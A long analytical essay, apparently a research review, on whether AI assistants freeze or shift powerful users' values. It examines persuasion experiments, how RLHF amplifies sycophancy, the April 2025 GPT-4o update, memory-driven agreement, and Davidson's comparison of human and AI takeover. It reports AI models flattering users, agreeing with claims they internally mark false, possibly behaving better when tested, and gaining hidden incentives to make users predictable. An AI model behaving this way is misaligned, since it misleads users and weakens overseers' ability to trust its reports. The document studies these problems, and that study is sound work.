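An assistant that never volunteers anything could still be enough if the ruler asks it the right questions. Herd expects the ruler's critics to prompt her to ask them. But she has to hear those critics first, and the prime minister's justice minister reaches her only as four measured lines in a summary. She might ask the assistant whether those lines are accurate, and it could truthfully say yes.

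His point about memory also covers fewer cases than it seems to. Someone who says "soften your framings" knows she is asking for comfort. The prime minister's requests removed friction too, but they were sensible for a busy person, so she has no reason to look back on them with unease. A ruler might also never make such a request, because a chief of staff set up the assistant or because it was already flattering when she got it.

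Rulers can also choose their assistants. One of Herd's opponents argues that they have always wanted yes-men and wouldn't accept an adviser that second-guessed them. Herd would probably answer that a bad adviser is too dangerous for a ruler to keep. This seems right while she still has rivals, since a general who believes his own propaganda tends to lose. But the ruler in Herd's forecast has no rivals left, so the security that is supposed to make her open to criticism also means she can ignore it with little risk.

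Herd might then fall back on curiosity and boredom, which he thinks would keep moral progress from stopping for good. But he also lists as a risk a basically good ruler who makes a huge moral mistake and then refuses or neglects to correct it forever. His example is failing to recognise that AI systems can have feelings that matter morally. Neglecting to correct the mistake would be passive value freezing, which can happen even if the ruler never asks for flattery.

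### Whether the answer moves her

Even if she asks and the assistant tells her plainly that the police are injuring people for no good reason, she might still discount it. Herd admits that his ruler can engage in motivated reasoning like anyone else, but he thinks she would do so less once she had nothing to fear.

Fear of being overthrown is only one cause of defensiveness. Plenty of people who live in safe countries and have all the money they need still can't bear to be told they were wrong. Admitting a mistake can be painful because of what it implies about one's past, and a ruler's mistakes may have killed people. More security wouldn't obviously make those mistakes easier to admit.

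*AI centralization and the one ring* raises a deeper worry about a ruler's security. It agrees that many people have good instincts, but adds that society works because people with broadly similar power influence and depend on each other, which helps steer them towards the common good. Someone with absolute power would escape much of that pressure. Herd would point out that dependence has also made rulers cruel, as when Leopold II brutalised people in the Congo for rubber. If both claims are true, a secure ruler would have one less reason to exploit people but also one less reason to listen to them, and listening is what matters for whether her values freeze.

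Reflection could also move her in a direction that nobody else would welcome. Herd expects it to make a ruler's beliefs and values more coherent, which he says would be very bad if the result is something others dislike. The prime minister cares a lot about order and a little about protest, and the two sometimes conflict. An honest assistant might point out the conflict, and she could resolve it by no longer caring about protest. Her values would have changed, but she would have lost the concern that might one day have led her to respond to the father's letter.

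### Who ends up with the power

How well a ruler listens also depends on who she is. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) compares a person using AI to seize power with AI systems seizing it for themselves. He leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad, though he presents this as a rough research note and has limited confidence in it.

Davidson's starting point is that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward AI systems only for being helpful and kind, and can watch them much more closely. He finds today's AI models nicer and more honest than people, but expects this to weaken if developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks such as software engineering, which reward getting things done. An AI system that had seized power would also be one whose training had gone badly wrong. And we know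 much less about the range of values AI systems might have, so the ones that took over could be far worse than average. He doesn't think this settles the matter, because whether someone seizes power depends more on respect for the law and for other people's freedom than on long-term goals.

The same selection applies to people. Davidson thinks people willing to take over the world are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Herd agrees that competition for power favours bad people, but describes the powerful as only modestly worse than average. Most of his evidence concerns people who held power under existing institutions, whereas Davidson is asking about someone who overthrew them. Becoming an elected prime minister selects for bad people much less strongly than overthrowing institutions does.

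Davidson partly supports Herd on competence. He thinks AI systems would make fewer disastrous mistakes than humans when dealing with threats, or when each side tries to commit to a course of action before the other does. But he adds that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. His claim is narrower than Herd's, because knowing how to respond to a threat is useful whatever one's values are, and a ruler could follow such advice for centuries without reconsidering what she wanted from her power.

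Davidson also accepts that a ruler who already has everything has less practical reason to mistreat people and might behave better once her position is safe. But that reasoning applies only to harm done for gain, and he worries separately about sadism and revenge. A ruler could still want revenge after she was secure, and a truthful assistant that did what she asked would make her better at getting it.

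## The case that assistants change their users' values instead of preserving them

People who take this third position think "freezing" is the wrong prediction, because the assistant itself might change a powerful person's values. The prime minister consults it more than she consults anyone else, and she trusts it. If it moves her values very far, the argument for freezing by default fails, because its fifth premise is that nothing besides friction does so.

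Her values could move towards the outlook of the assistant or of the company that built it. If the assistant's answers always give protest a little more weight than she does, she might come to do the same. Her values could instead become more extreme, so that she starts by ranking order above protest and ends by seeing no point in protest at all. They could also drift aimlessly, through many small changes, until she holds convictions that neither she nor the developer would have chosen. The case for aimless drift is mostly theoretical. It happens in the equations of Tomašev and colleagues when a user's circumstances stop correcting her random changes of mind.

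### Utilitarian, Confucian or Christian

Herd expects long reflection to lead to a concern with everyone's wellbeing and freedom, which he calls, roughly, "libertarian utilitarianism". The critic who doubted that comfortable rulers improve finds this prediction far too specific. The critic thinks a ruler's later values would depend on the ideas her assistant uses to describe her choices.

Suppose the assistant regularly points out conflicts between what a powerful user says today and what she said yesterday, and offers to help her resolve them. If she isn't too proud, she might agree, learn to care about consistency and eventually decide to improve life for everybody. The critic thinks current assistants do tend to encourage this change, mostly because many of the people who built them think this way.

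But an assistant could also tell her that studying Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology would make her happier, or recommend an ideology that an AI system had designed to be as appealing as possible. The critic adds that such advice could be correct. This complicates Herd's argument, in which the ruler relies on an assistant that tells her the truth. If several ways of life would each suit her, an honest assistant could bring up any of them. His forecast may still hold, since it mostly needs a ruler with some goodwill, but her values would depend on how the assistant framed her choices.

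The critic's argument is strongest for a ruler without a settled outlook. A prime minister who is a lifelong Methodist has probably heard of Confucianism and may ignore an assistant's suggestion to consider it.

Current assistants have outlooks of a sort. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), most larger models lean slightly left on average, but models from the same family differ, and a single model may lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights. An assistant could therefore push the prime minister to the right on one issue and to the left on another. Developers publish rules about how their assistants should handle contested questions, but even a careful answer has to put some considerations before others.

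### How far a conversation can move someone

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to.

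The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the humans did. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the different groups of human persuaders. In the fourth experiment, AI raised the average donation to a children's charity by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

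AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to the length and speed of a debater's messages, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The prime minister's assistant may have the same advantage, since it supplies her with claims all day. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell them apart, so Herd's truthful assistant could be as persuasive as a dishonest one.

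Most of the effect faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had found that 36–42% of the effect remained after one month.

A prime minister would have thousands of conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition sustains the effect or adds to it. Suppose the effects simply add up. If she has one such conversation a week, and each adds 12.9 points that shrink at a steady rate to 1.9 over ten months, her agreement would end up almost 300 points higher on a 100-point scale, which is impossible. Later conversations must therefore add less, but her total shift could still be 5 points or 50.

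She also knows a great deal about policing, unlike the participants. AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among better-informed people (5.4 points, against 7.0 for the less informed). These AI systems were also instructed to persuade, whereas her assistant is not.

### Strong convictions and moral judgments

An assistant may easily change people's opinions on school uniforms or local taxes without changing their deeper convictions. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions against a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had details such as the participant's age, education and politics, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the cases where one side did better. On the topics people felt most strongly about, this advantage was no longer statistically significant,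 but the estimate was still fairly large, so the experiment may have been too small to detect an advantage.

The result is also weaker evidence that personalization makes GPT-4 more persuasive than it first appeared. After Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error, GPT-4 with personal details was no longer significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without them (P = 0.07).

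In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. The conversations suggest that moderates were easier to convince and that people with more extreme views sometimes held more stubbornly to their views when the chatbot disagreed. A prime minister with strong views on public order might react the same way.

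Conversations with an AI can change some firm convictions. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their specific reasons with evidence. This produced the lasting 20% drop in belief mentioned earlier. The study's public data record, *Data from* (2024), gained a correction file in September 2026 and now lists 2,044 people in the main analyses, compared with 2,190 in the original abstract. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that such conversations work even when people think the AI is a human. But evidence can refute a conspiracy theory more easily than a value judgment, such as ranking order above protest.

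*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* comes closer to measuring values. Its 53 participants, mostly young adults in Hong Kong, rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain events were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. When the chatbot argued for stricter judgments, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. The paper claims the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but the later ratings didn't differ significantly from those taken right after the conversation.

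Low ratings might have risen and high ones fallen simply because extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time, although the researchers report further analyses that rule this out. The effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers was weak and inconsistent. Someone could also judge one manager more leniently while caring about fairness as much as before. So the experiment shows that a chatbot can change moral judgments about particular cases, but not that it changes the principles behind them.

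### Influence that nobody intends

The prime minister's assistant mostly drafts and summarizes. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with a similar kind of help, in which 1,506 people were asked to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from a version of the older model GPT-3 that favoured one side. Afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted views about as much in the other direction (0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for the favourable one).

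Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of participants whose view the assistant supported found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. Noticing a slant seems to protect people somewhat from being persuaded. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less effective at talking people out of misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

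But when a writer argued strongly against the view that Jakesch and colleagues wanted the model to promote, GPT-3's suggestions began to follow the writer. The researchers brought them back by inserting a hidden instruction into the text just before the writer's latest sentence. Without that instruction, GPT-3 would have helped the prime minister argue for whatever she already thought. This supports the case that assistants freeze users' values, at least for a model of that age.

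*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) gives weak support to the same conclusion. The study had 83 participants. Among those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 33% of those whose chatbot always agreed and 31% of those with a balanced one. The difference between the disagreeing and agreeing chatbots wasn't statistically significant. We also can't tell how many people would have changed their minds without a chatbot, because all three groups talked to one.

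An engineer who uses language models to turn written requirements into formal specifications has argued that even an honest assistant can change a politician's thinking. A language model compresses human writing into a simplified picture of how people think. A politician asks it a question, gets a well-made answer that suits what she already believed, and adopts it as her own position. When she repeats it in public, listeners hear analysis and may not know that an AI system helped write it. Over time, her messier thinking loses its complexity and comes to match the model's simpler version. This can happen even if the assistant passes every available test for honesty, sycophancy and calibration (whether its confidence matches its accuracy).

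One reader replied that the problem is sycophancy, and hoped that employers who pay for accuracy would give developers a reason to reduce it. Sycophancy is only part of the problem, because a politician can also adopt an accurate and unflattering answer without thinking it through. Another reader objected that politicians have long left much of their thinking to staff and lobbyists, and that AI mostly makes this easier. They expect the real danger to come later, from very persuasive AI systems that deliberately push their own positions.

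The comparison with staff is a good objection. The best answer may be that rival politicians have different advisers, while many of them could end up using the same few assistants. The engineer describes a pattern noticed at work and has no measurements of how often it occurs.

### The same view, held more strongly

One of Herd's opponents expects that a ruler with a yes-man assistant would lose touch with reality, as some autocrats have, and come to see other people as less important or even less real. This could happen even if the assistant introduced no new ideas. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), reports the effect named in its title.

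Arguing for a position can also strengthen a person's belief in it. Salvi and colleagues assigned participants a side, and in three of the four kinds of debate people tended to end up closer to that side. The exception was debates in which GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent. A prime minister spends much of her time defending her own side, and an assistant that writes good speeches lets her defend it more.

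*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Reddit. After ChatGPT's release, liberal-leaning commenters posted more liberal comments and conservative-leaning commenters posted more conservative ones, while neutral commenters moved only about a tenth as much. Many other things happened in politics over the same period, so ChatGPT may not be the cause.

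An experiment on much simpler judgments suggests a different way assistants could change values. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether sets of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy. They began with a small bias that faded with practice, but working with a biased AI system then increased it. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. The AI therefore influenced people by contradicting them, which an assistant that only flatters would rarely do. But people could only answer sad or happy, so the experiment couldn't show whether agreement made anyone more certain.

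### How to tell freezing from movement

Evidence that assistants influence people doesn't by itself count against freezing, because the influence could pull people back towards their earlier values, as it does in the model by Tomašev and colleagues.

An assistant can also freeze one aspect of a person's outlook while changing another. The prime minister might never again ask whether order should come before protest, while her preference for order grows stronger every year. Or the assistant might change only her policies, for example by showing her that marches with short notice are more orderly. Most of the persuasion experiments measured opinions about facts or policies, so their results are compatible with values hardly changing.

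An assistant could also change a user's values first and freeze them later. Tomašev and colleagues mention the concern that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make their users' preferences more predictable. An assistant might shift the prime minister's values until she was easy to serve, and they could then stay fixed. If the same assistant moved many leaders towards one outlook, none of them would have kept their original values, but the values of powerful people would be much less varied, which would bring the world closer to value lock-in.

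Invented numbers on the earlier scale, from −1 (protest first) to 1 (order first), show how these possibilities would differ. The prime minister starts at 0.6 and the leader of the opposition at −0.4. Both use an assistant whose own answers score −0.1. The row for aimless drift shows just one of many possible results.

| What happens over ten years | Prime minister | Opposition leader | Gap between them |
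|---|---|---|---|
| Both freeze | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Both move halfway to the assistant's outlook | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Both views become half as strong again | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| Both drift aimlessly | 0.4 | −0.7 | 1.1 |

Average change across many users would be a poor measure. Random drift averages out to about zero, as does the change when people on two evenly matched sides become more extreme. Either could be mistaken for freezing. Researchers would have to compare each person's change with their starting point. They would also need to measure that starting point more than once, because an unusually high or low score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, which can look like a pull towards the assistant's views.

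A study of whether assistants freeze or change their users' values would need a comparison group without an assistant, because freezing means that people change less than they otherwise would. Giving some users an assistant with a different outlook would show whether people move towards their assistant's outlook. The researchers would have to ask how people choose between values in many situations, keep those questions separate from questions about beliefs and policies, and repeat them for years.

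Even then, a person's score could stay the same because she had thought hard about her values and decided to keep them. A better test would give people with and without an assistant the same good reason to reconsider, such as the father's letter, and compare how seriously they take it. Mayors or company managers might volunteer for such a study, though prime ministers are unlikely to.

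## Does flattery fade as assistants become more capable?

Herd expects sycophancy to shrink before AI systems become capable enough to take over the world. If he is right, the prime minister's flattering assistant is a temporary problem, and a later version will tell her what this one leaves out. But greater capability removes only the flattery that comes from ignorance, and an assistant may also flatter because its training rewarded agreement.

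### How training on approval produces agreement

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then shape its behaviour with people's judgments, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A separate program called a reward model learns from many such choices to give higher scores to replies that people would probably choose. The developer then optimizes the assistant to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

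A slight bias among the raters can grow a great deal along the way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. Suppose the prime minister tells her assistant that her policing bill is fair to protesters. One possible reply agrees with her and another disagrees, both are equally good, and raters choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. The usual reward model assumes that:

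P(raters choose agreement) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Here g is the gap between the two replies' scores. For a probability of 55%, g has to be ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

The optimization step maximizes the average score minus the penalty. The penalty is a weight multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the assistant's replies have moved from those of the starting model. The best solution multiplies the starting odds of agreement:

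new odds = old odds × e^(g / weight)

With a weight of 0.1, the multiplier is about 7.4. If the starting model was equally likely to agree or disagree, the trained assistant agrees 7.4 times for every time it disagrees, or 88% of the time. This happens even though the raters were nearly indifferent and nobody intended to train the assistant to flatter.

The same formula gives the share of agreeing replies after training for other starting models and other raters:

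| Starting model agrees | Raters choose agreement 45% of the time | Raters choose agreement 55% of the time | Raters choose agreement 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 12% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% of the time | 1.5% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% of the time | 0.1% | 7% | 37% |

The rater percentages and the weight are invented for illustration. The derivation also assumes unlimited rater data and perfect optimization, which real training only approximates.

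When raters lean slightly towards correction, the same step makes the assistant less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues tested how often each happens. They took factual questions in which the user had included a wrong answer or a challenge, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. So training on approval favoured correcting the user more often than not, at least on questions with known answers.

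The bias also favours whatever the user seems to believe rather than one political side, so a reward model can learn it even from data that covers both sides of an issue equally. The same assistant could agree with both the prime minister and the leader of the opposition, and a check for left-wing or right-wing slant might find nothing wrong.

Raters may choose the reply that agrees with the user because they share the user's mistaken belief, or because agreeing seems kinder even when they don't share it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that training produces more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own questions, because they then reward answers that match their own opinions. If they're right, an assistant that learned from the prime minister's own reactions would be especially prone to sycophancy, because she would write every question and judge every answer.

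### Ignorance and incentive

Sycophancy can come from ignorance, when the assistant can't tell that the user is wrong, or from incentive, when it can tell and agrees anyway. Researchers can separate the two by asking a question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion attached. An assistant that gives the wrong answer both times probably doesn't know the right one. If it answers correctly at first and then sides with the user, the opinion changed its answer. Pandey's models showed the second kind of sycophancy when they agreed with errors that their internal signals marked as false.

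Some of this deference is reasonable. If the prime minister has worked on policing for ten years and the assistant has only a vague estimate of how many marches end in violence, her confidence is evidence the assistant should consider. An assistant that knew more would have less reason to defer to her.

Capability also limits the effect of raters' bias. Shapira and colleagues point out that training hardly increases agreement when the starting model is confident of its answer whatever the user thinks. In the table, a model that agrees with a false claim 1% of the time before training does so 7% of the time afterward if raters choose agreement 55% of the time. This protection weakens if raters are more biased, although they would probably prefer correction when a mistake is obvious.

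Greater capability doesn't help much with the question of whether order should come before protest. Even a very capable model may have no confident answer, so its starting odds of favoring either side could stay close to even, where a slight bias among raters has the largest effect. Developers can check automatically whether mathematics is correct or a computer program works, and reward the model without relying on anyone's opinion. They have no such check for the fairness of a policing bill. Flattery about values could therefore persist even as flattery about facts fades.

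*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews early tests in which sycophancy tended to increase with model size. Those tests are several years old, and developers have since begun to train against sycophancy, so we can't infer much from them about how often today's assistants flatter. But they do suggest that any improvement since then didn't come from size alone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

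On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that accidentally made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

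OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), tentatively attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before the release had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went with the users' judgment. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add such tests.

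GPT-4o's flattery followed a single update in April 2025, in which OpenAI changed what it rewarded, but the model hadn't become less capable. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also came from people judging answers to their own messages. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

The quick reversal is less reassuring in the prime minister's case, because OpenAI was monitoring feedback from a very large number of people and its staff could compare the new version with the old one. If a private assistant gradually adapted to one person's approval, the only user who could complain would have little reason to, because the assistant pleased them.

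### How common flattery is now

Sycophancy is much less common in current assistants than that episode might suggest, at least in ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, people wanted personal guidance, for example on whether to take a job. A Claude model graded whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave proportionate praise and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these guidance conversations.

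The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude often had only one side of the story and agreed that the other person was to blame. The prime minister's assistant would also have only her side when she described an argument with her justice minister.

Anthropic distinguished nine subjects and lists only relationships and spirituality as exceptions to Claude's generally low rate of flattery. Ethics was also one of the nine, and its questions lack checkable answers too, so something besides checkability must affect how often Claude flatters people.

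Pressure from users may partly explain sycophancy. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which people pushed back, compared with 9% of those in which they didn't. People also pushed back more often when discussing relationships. These correlations don't establish that pushback caused the sycophancy, but they are a reason to worry about users who aren't used to hearing no.

Anthropic then wrote made-up relationship problems based on the ways people push back and used them to train newer models. Claude wrote two responses to each problem, and another instance of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. A capable model can help reduce sycophancy by judging replies in place of people who like agreement.

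In a stress test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and it also improved on other kinds of guidance. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many things change between models. Each model had to continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had flattered the user, which makes it hard to change course. The test may also favour newer models somewhat, because the conversations were chosen based on older models' failures.

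Other results also suggest that newer models are less sycophantic. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety tests, calls sycophancy "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but notes a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a secondary table of results for OpenAI's models, gives GPT-4o a prevalence score of 14.5, compared with 5.2 and 4 for two versions of GPT-5. Lower scores mean less sycophancy.

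These numbers can't reliably be read as one downward trend. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that scores from different cards are generally not comparable because it keeps changing its tests and graders. Sycophancy isn't among the seven most important points about the model's safety listed at the start of the card. OpenAI also cautions that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits what its alignment tests can establish. If that applied to sycophancy, a capable assistant could seem franker in a test than it was in the prime minister's office.

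Sycophancy is trending down on developers' own tests, which supports part of Herd's prediction. But newer models are more capable and have also had more training against flattery, and we can't tell from these results how much each contributed. The cause matters if a ruler's assistant comes from a developer who has no wish to make it argue with her.

### What memory does

Unlike most tested systems, the prime minister's assistant also has ten years of her work to draw on. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to her situation than tests with single questions do. The researchers asked 38 students at American colleges to use a chatbot for two weeks as they normally would. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation. Participants sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics including coursework,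 health and money.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without this material. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were wrong, and the forum had decided that all ten were. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't hint at any wrongdoing. GPT-4o judged the replies and matched the majority verdict of three human annotators about 82% of the time in a sample of 300.

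Some replies drew on a student's whole conversation history. Others drew on a memory profile, a summary of the student that a model had extracted from the history. The changes below are regression estimates in percentage points, relative to replies without any such material:

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
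| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

The starting rates are far higher than Anthropic's 9% because the user was in the wrong in every scenario. In everyday conversations, people are often right, or ask questions that leave little room for flattery.

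For three of the models, a memory profile summarizing the user increased agreement much more than the complete history did. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because the profile came with a prompt telling the model to personalize its answer. If so, the extra agreement comes more from a developer asking the assistant to use what it remembers than from the memory itself.

Sycophancy also rose when the researchers filled the conversation with text that contained nothing about the user, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Jain suggested to Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. An assistant could therefore become more agreeable over a long working day even if it learned nothing about its user.

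The most encouraging result for Herd came from GPT 5.1, the newest model in the study and the only one that didn't become significantly more sycophantic with either kind of material about the user. But without context, it still failed to mention any wrongdoing in 41% of its replies. The researchers couldn't test the memory systems in commercial products, so they built a simple one of their own. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

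### Agreeing with her and seeing things her way

Jain and colleagues distinguish agreement sycophancy, in which an assistant approves of the user too readily, from perspective sycophancy, in which it mirrors the user's point of view too closely. An assistant that tells a prime minister she was right to ban a march is agreeing with her. If she asks for a neutral briefing on marches and it writes about crowd control and police overtime, it is mirroring her point of view, even though it hasn't endorsed anything.

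To measure mirroring, the researchers asked two models to explain one policy the American government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Participants compared explanations written with and without their conversation history and rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each matched their politics. The history alone made no significant difference, but explanations written with it matched a participant's views more closely when the model had correctly inferred those views. A very accurate picture of someone's politics, compared with none, raised the rating by about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

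These effects are modest, and the students had given the models limited material. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71% of participants at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. The prime minister's assistant writes her speeches, so it would hardly need to guess her politics.

Mirroring is the part of sycophancy most likely to survive better models, because it depends on understanding the user correctly. An assistant that knew more about policing would make fewer factual mistakes on her behalf, but it could also use better knowledge of her to fit its briefings more closely to her outlook. Mirroring is also harder to notice. Du and colleagues observe that AI flattery typically appears only after a user has revealed an opinion or feeling, but an assistant with a good memory already has her opinions before she asks anything.

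Some mirroring is good service, such as using examples from a user's own profession. Jain and colleagues accept that deciding when mirroring becomes excessive requires a value judgment. Passive value freezing depends largely on whether a powerful user's briefings still include the considerations that someone with different values would have raised. The study's ratings can't show this, because an explanation could match a student's politics and still mention the best objections to the student's views.

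### What would settle the question

Two weeks is short, and Jain and colleagues expect longer use to produce stronger mirroring, though they haven't tested this. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper calling for assistants that serve people's long-term well-being, explain why such effects are easy to miss. Developers can easily ask which of two replies someone prefers, but they rarely learn whether the person regretted following the advice months later. Training and testing therefore focus on the next reply, and developers overlook small nudges that add up over many conversations.

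A better study would follow successive models from the same developer through months of personalized use and ask each one the same questions with memory on and off. If sycophancy fell only with memory off, published scores could keep improving while the prime minister noticed no difference. The study would have to cover value judgments as well as facts, and measure mirroring separately from agreement. It should also include cases in which the user is right, so that an assistant couldn't do well by objecting to everything.

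The users would need to include high-status people. Du and colleagues argue that AI flattery, unlike a courtier's, doesn't depend on the user's rank, because the same statistical tendencies apply to every user. On that view, a prime minister would get about as much flattery as a student. But an assistant with memory has a record of her office, and its training data contain many examples of how people address the powerful.

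Researchers could start cheaply by giving a model two user histories that are identical except that one belongs to a prime minister and the other to a retired teacher, then comparing its answers to the same bad idea. This would isolate the effect of the user's position. It wouldn't show how real officeholders talk to their assistants, or how much they push back when they don't like an answer. Studying that would require some ministers or chief executives to let researchers read months of their conversations.

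## Does an agreeable assistant stop people from reconsidering?

A prime minister might hear her assistant's praise and think no more about it. For her values to freeze, the assistant's agreement has to make her surer of herself or less willing to reconsider what she has done. In the equations of Tomašev and colleagues, this would appear as a lower w, the strength with which her circumstances correct her. Several recent experiments and models address this question, though the experiments mostly studied ordinary people for a few minutes at a time.

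### Compared with human advisers

An assistant reduces the disagreement a person encounters only if it objects less often than the people it replaces would have. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 AI models with human advisers on 3,027 requests for personal advice. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

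The figure is in percentage points. The preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title gives the rates for these requests. Human advisers approved of what the person had done or planned in 39% of cases, and the models did so in 77–94%, or 87% on average. The models therefore approved more than twice as often, a gap of 48 points. The 49 seems to be an average of this gap and the results of two other tests. In one, the models sided 51% of the time with the writers of 2,000 Reddit posts, all of whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. In the other, which had no human comparison, the models endorsed various harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents, 47% of the time.

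However, the percentages for advice leave out replies that took no clear side, which were the majority. If we count every reply in the preprint's data, people clearly approved about 12% of the time and the average model about 25%. The models still approved about twice as often, but the gap shrinks to 13 points.

The human advisers were newspaper columnists and the Reddit users whose comments got the most votes. They could be blunt without risk to themselves, while an official who tells the prime minister she is wrong may suffer for it. Her assistant therefore probably increases the agreement she hears by less than these figures suggest. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones seem to flatter less.

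### After a quarrel

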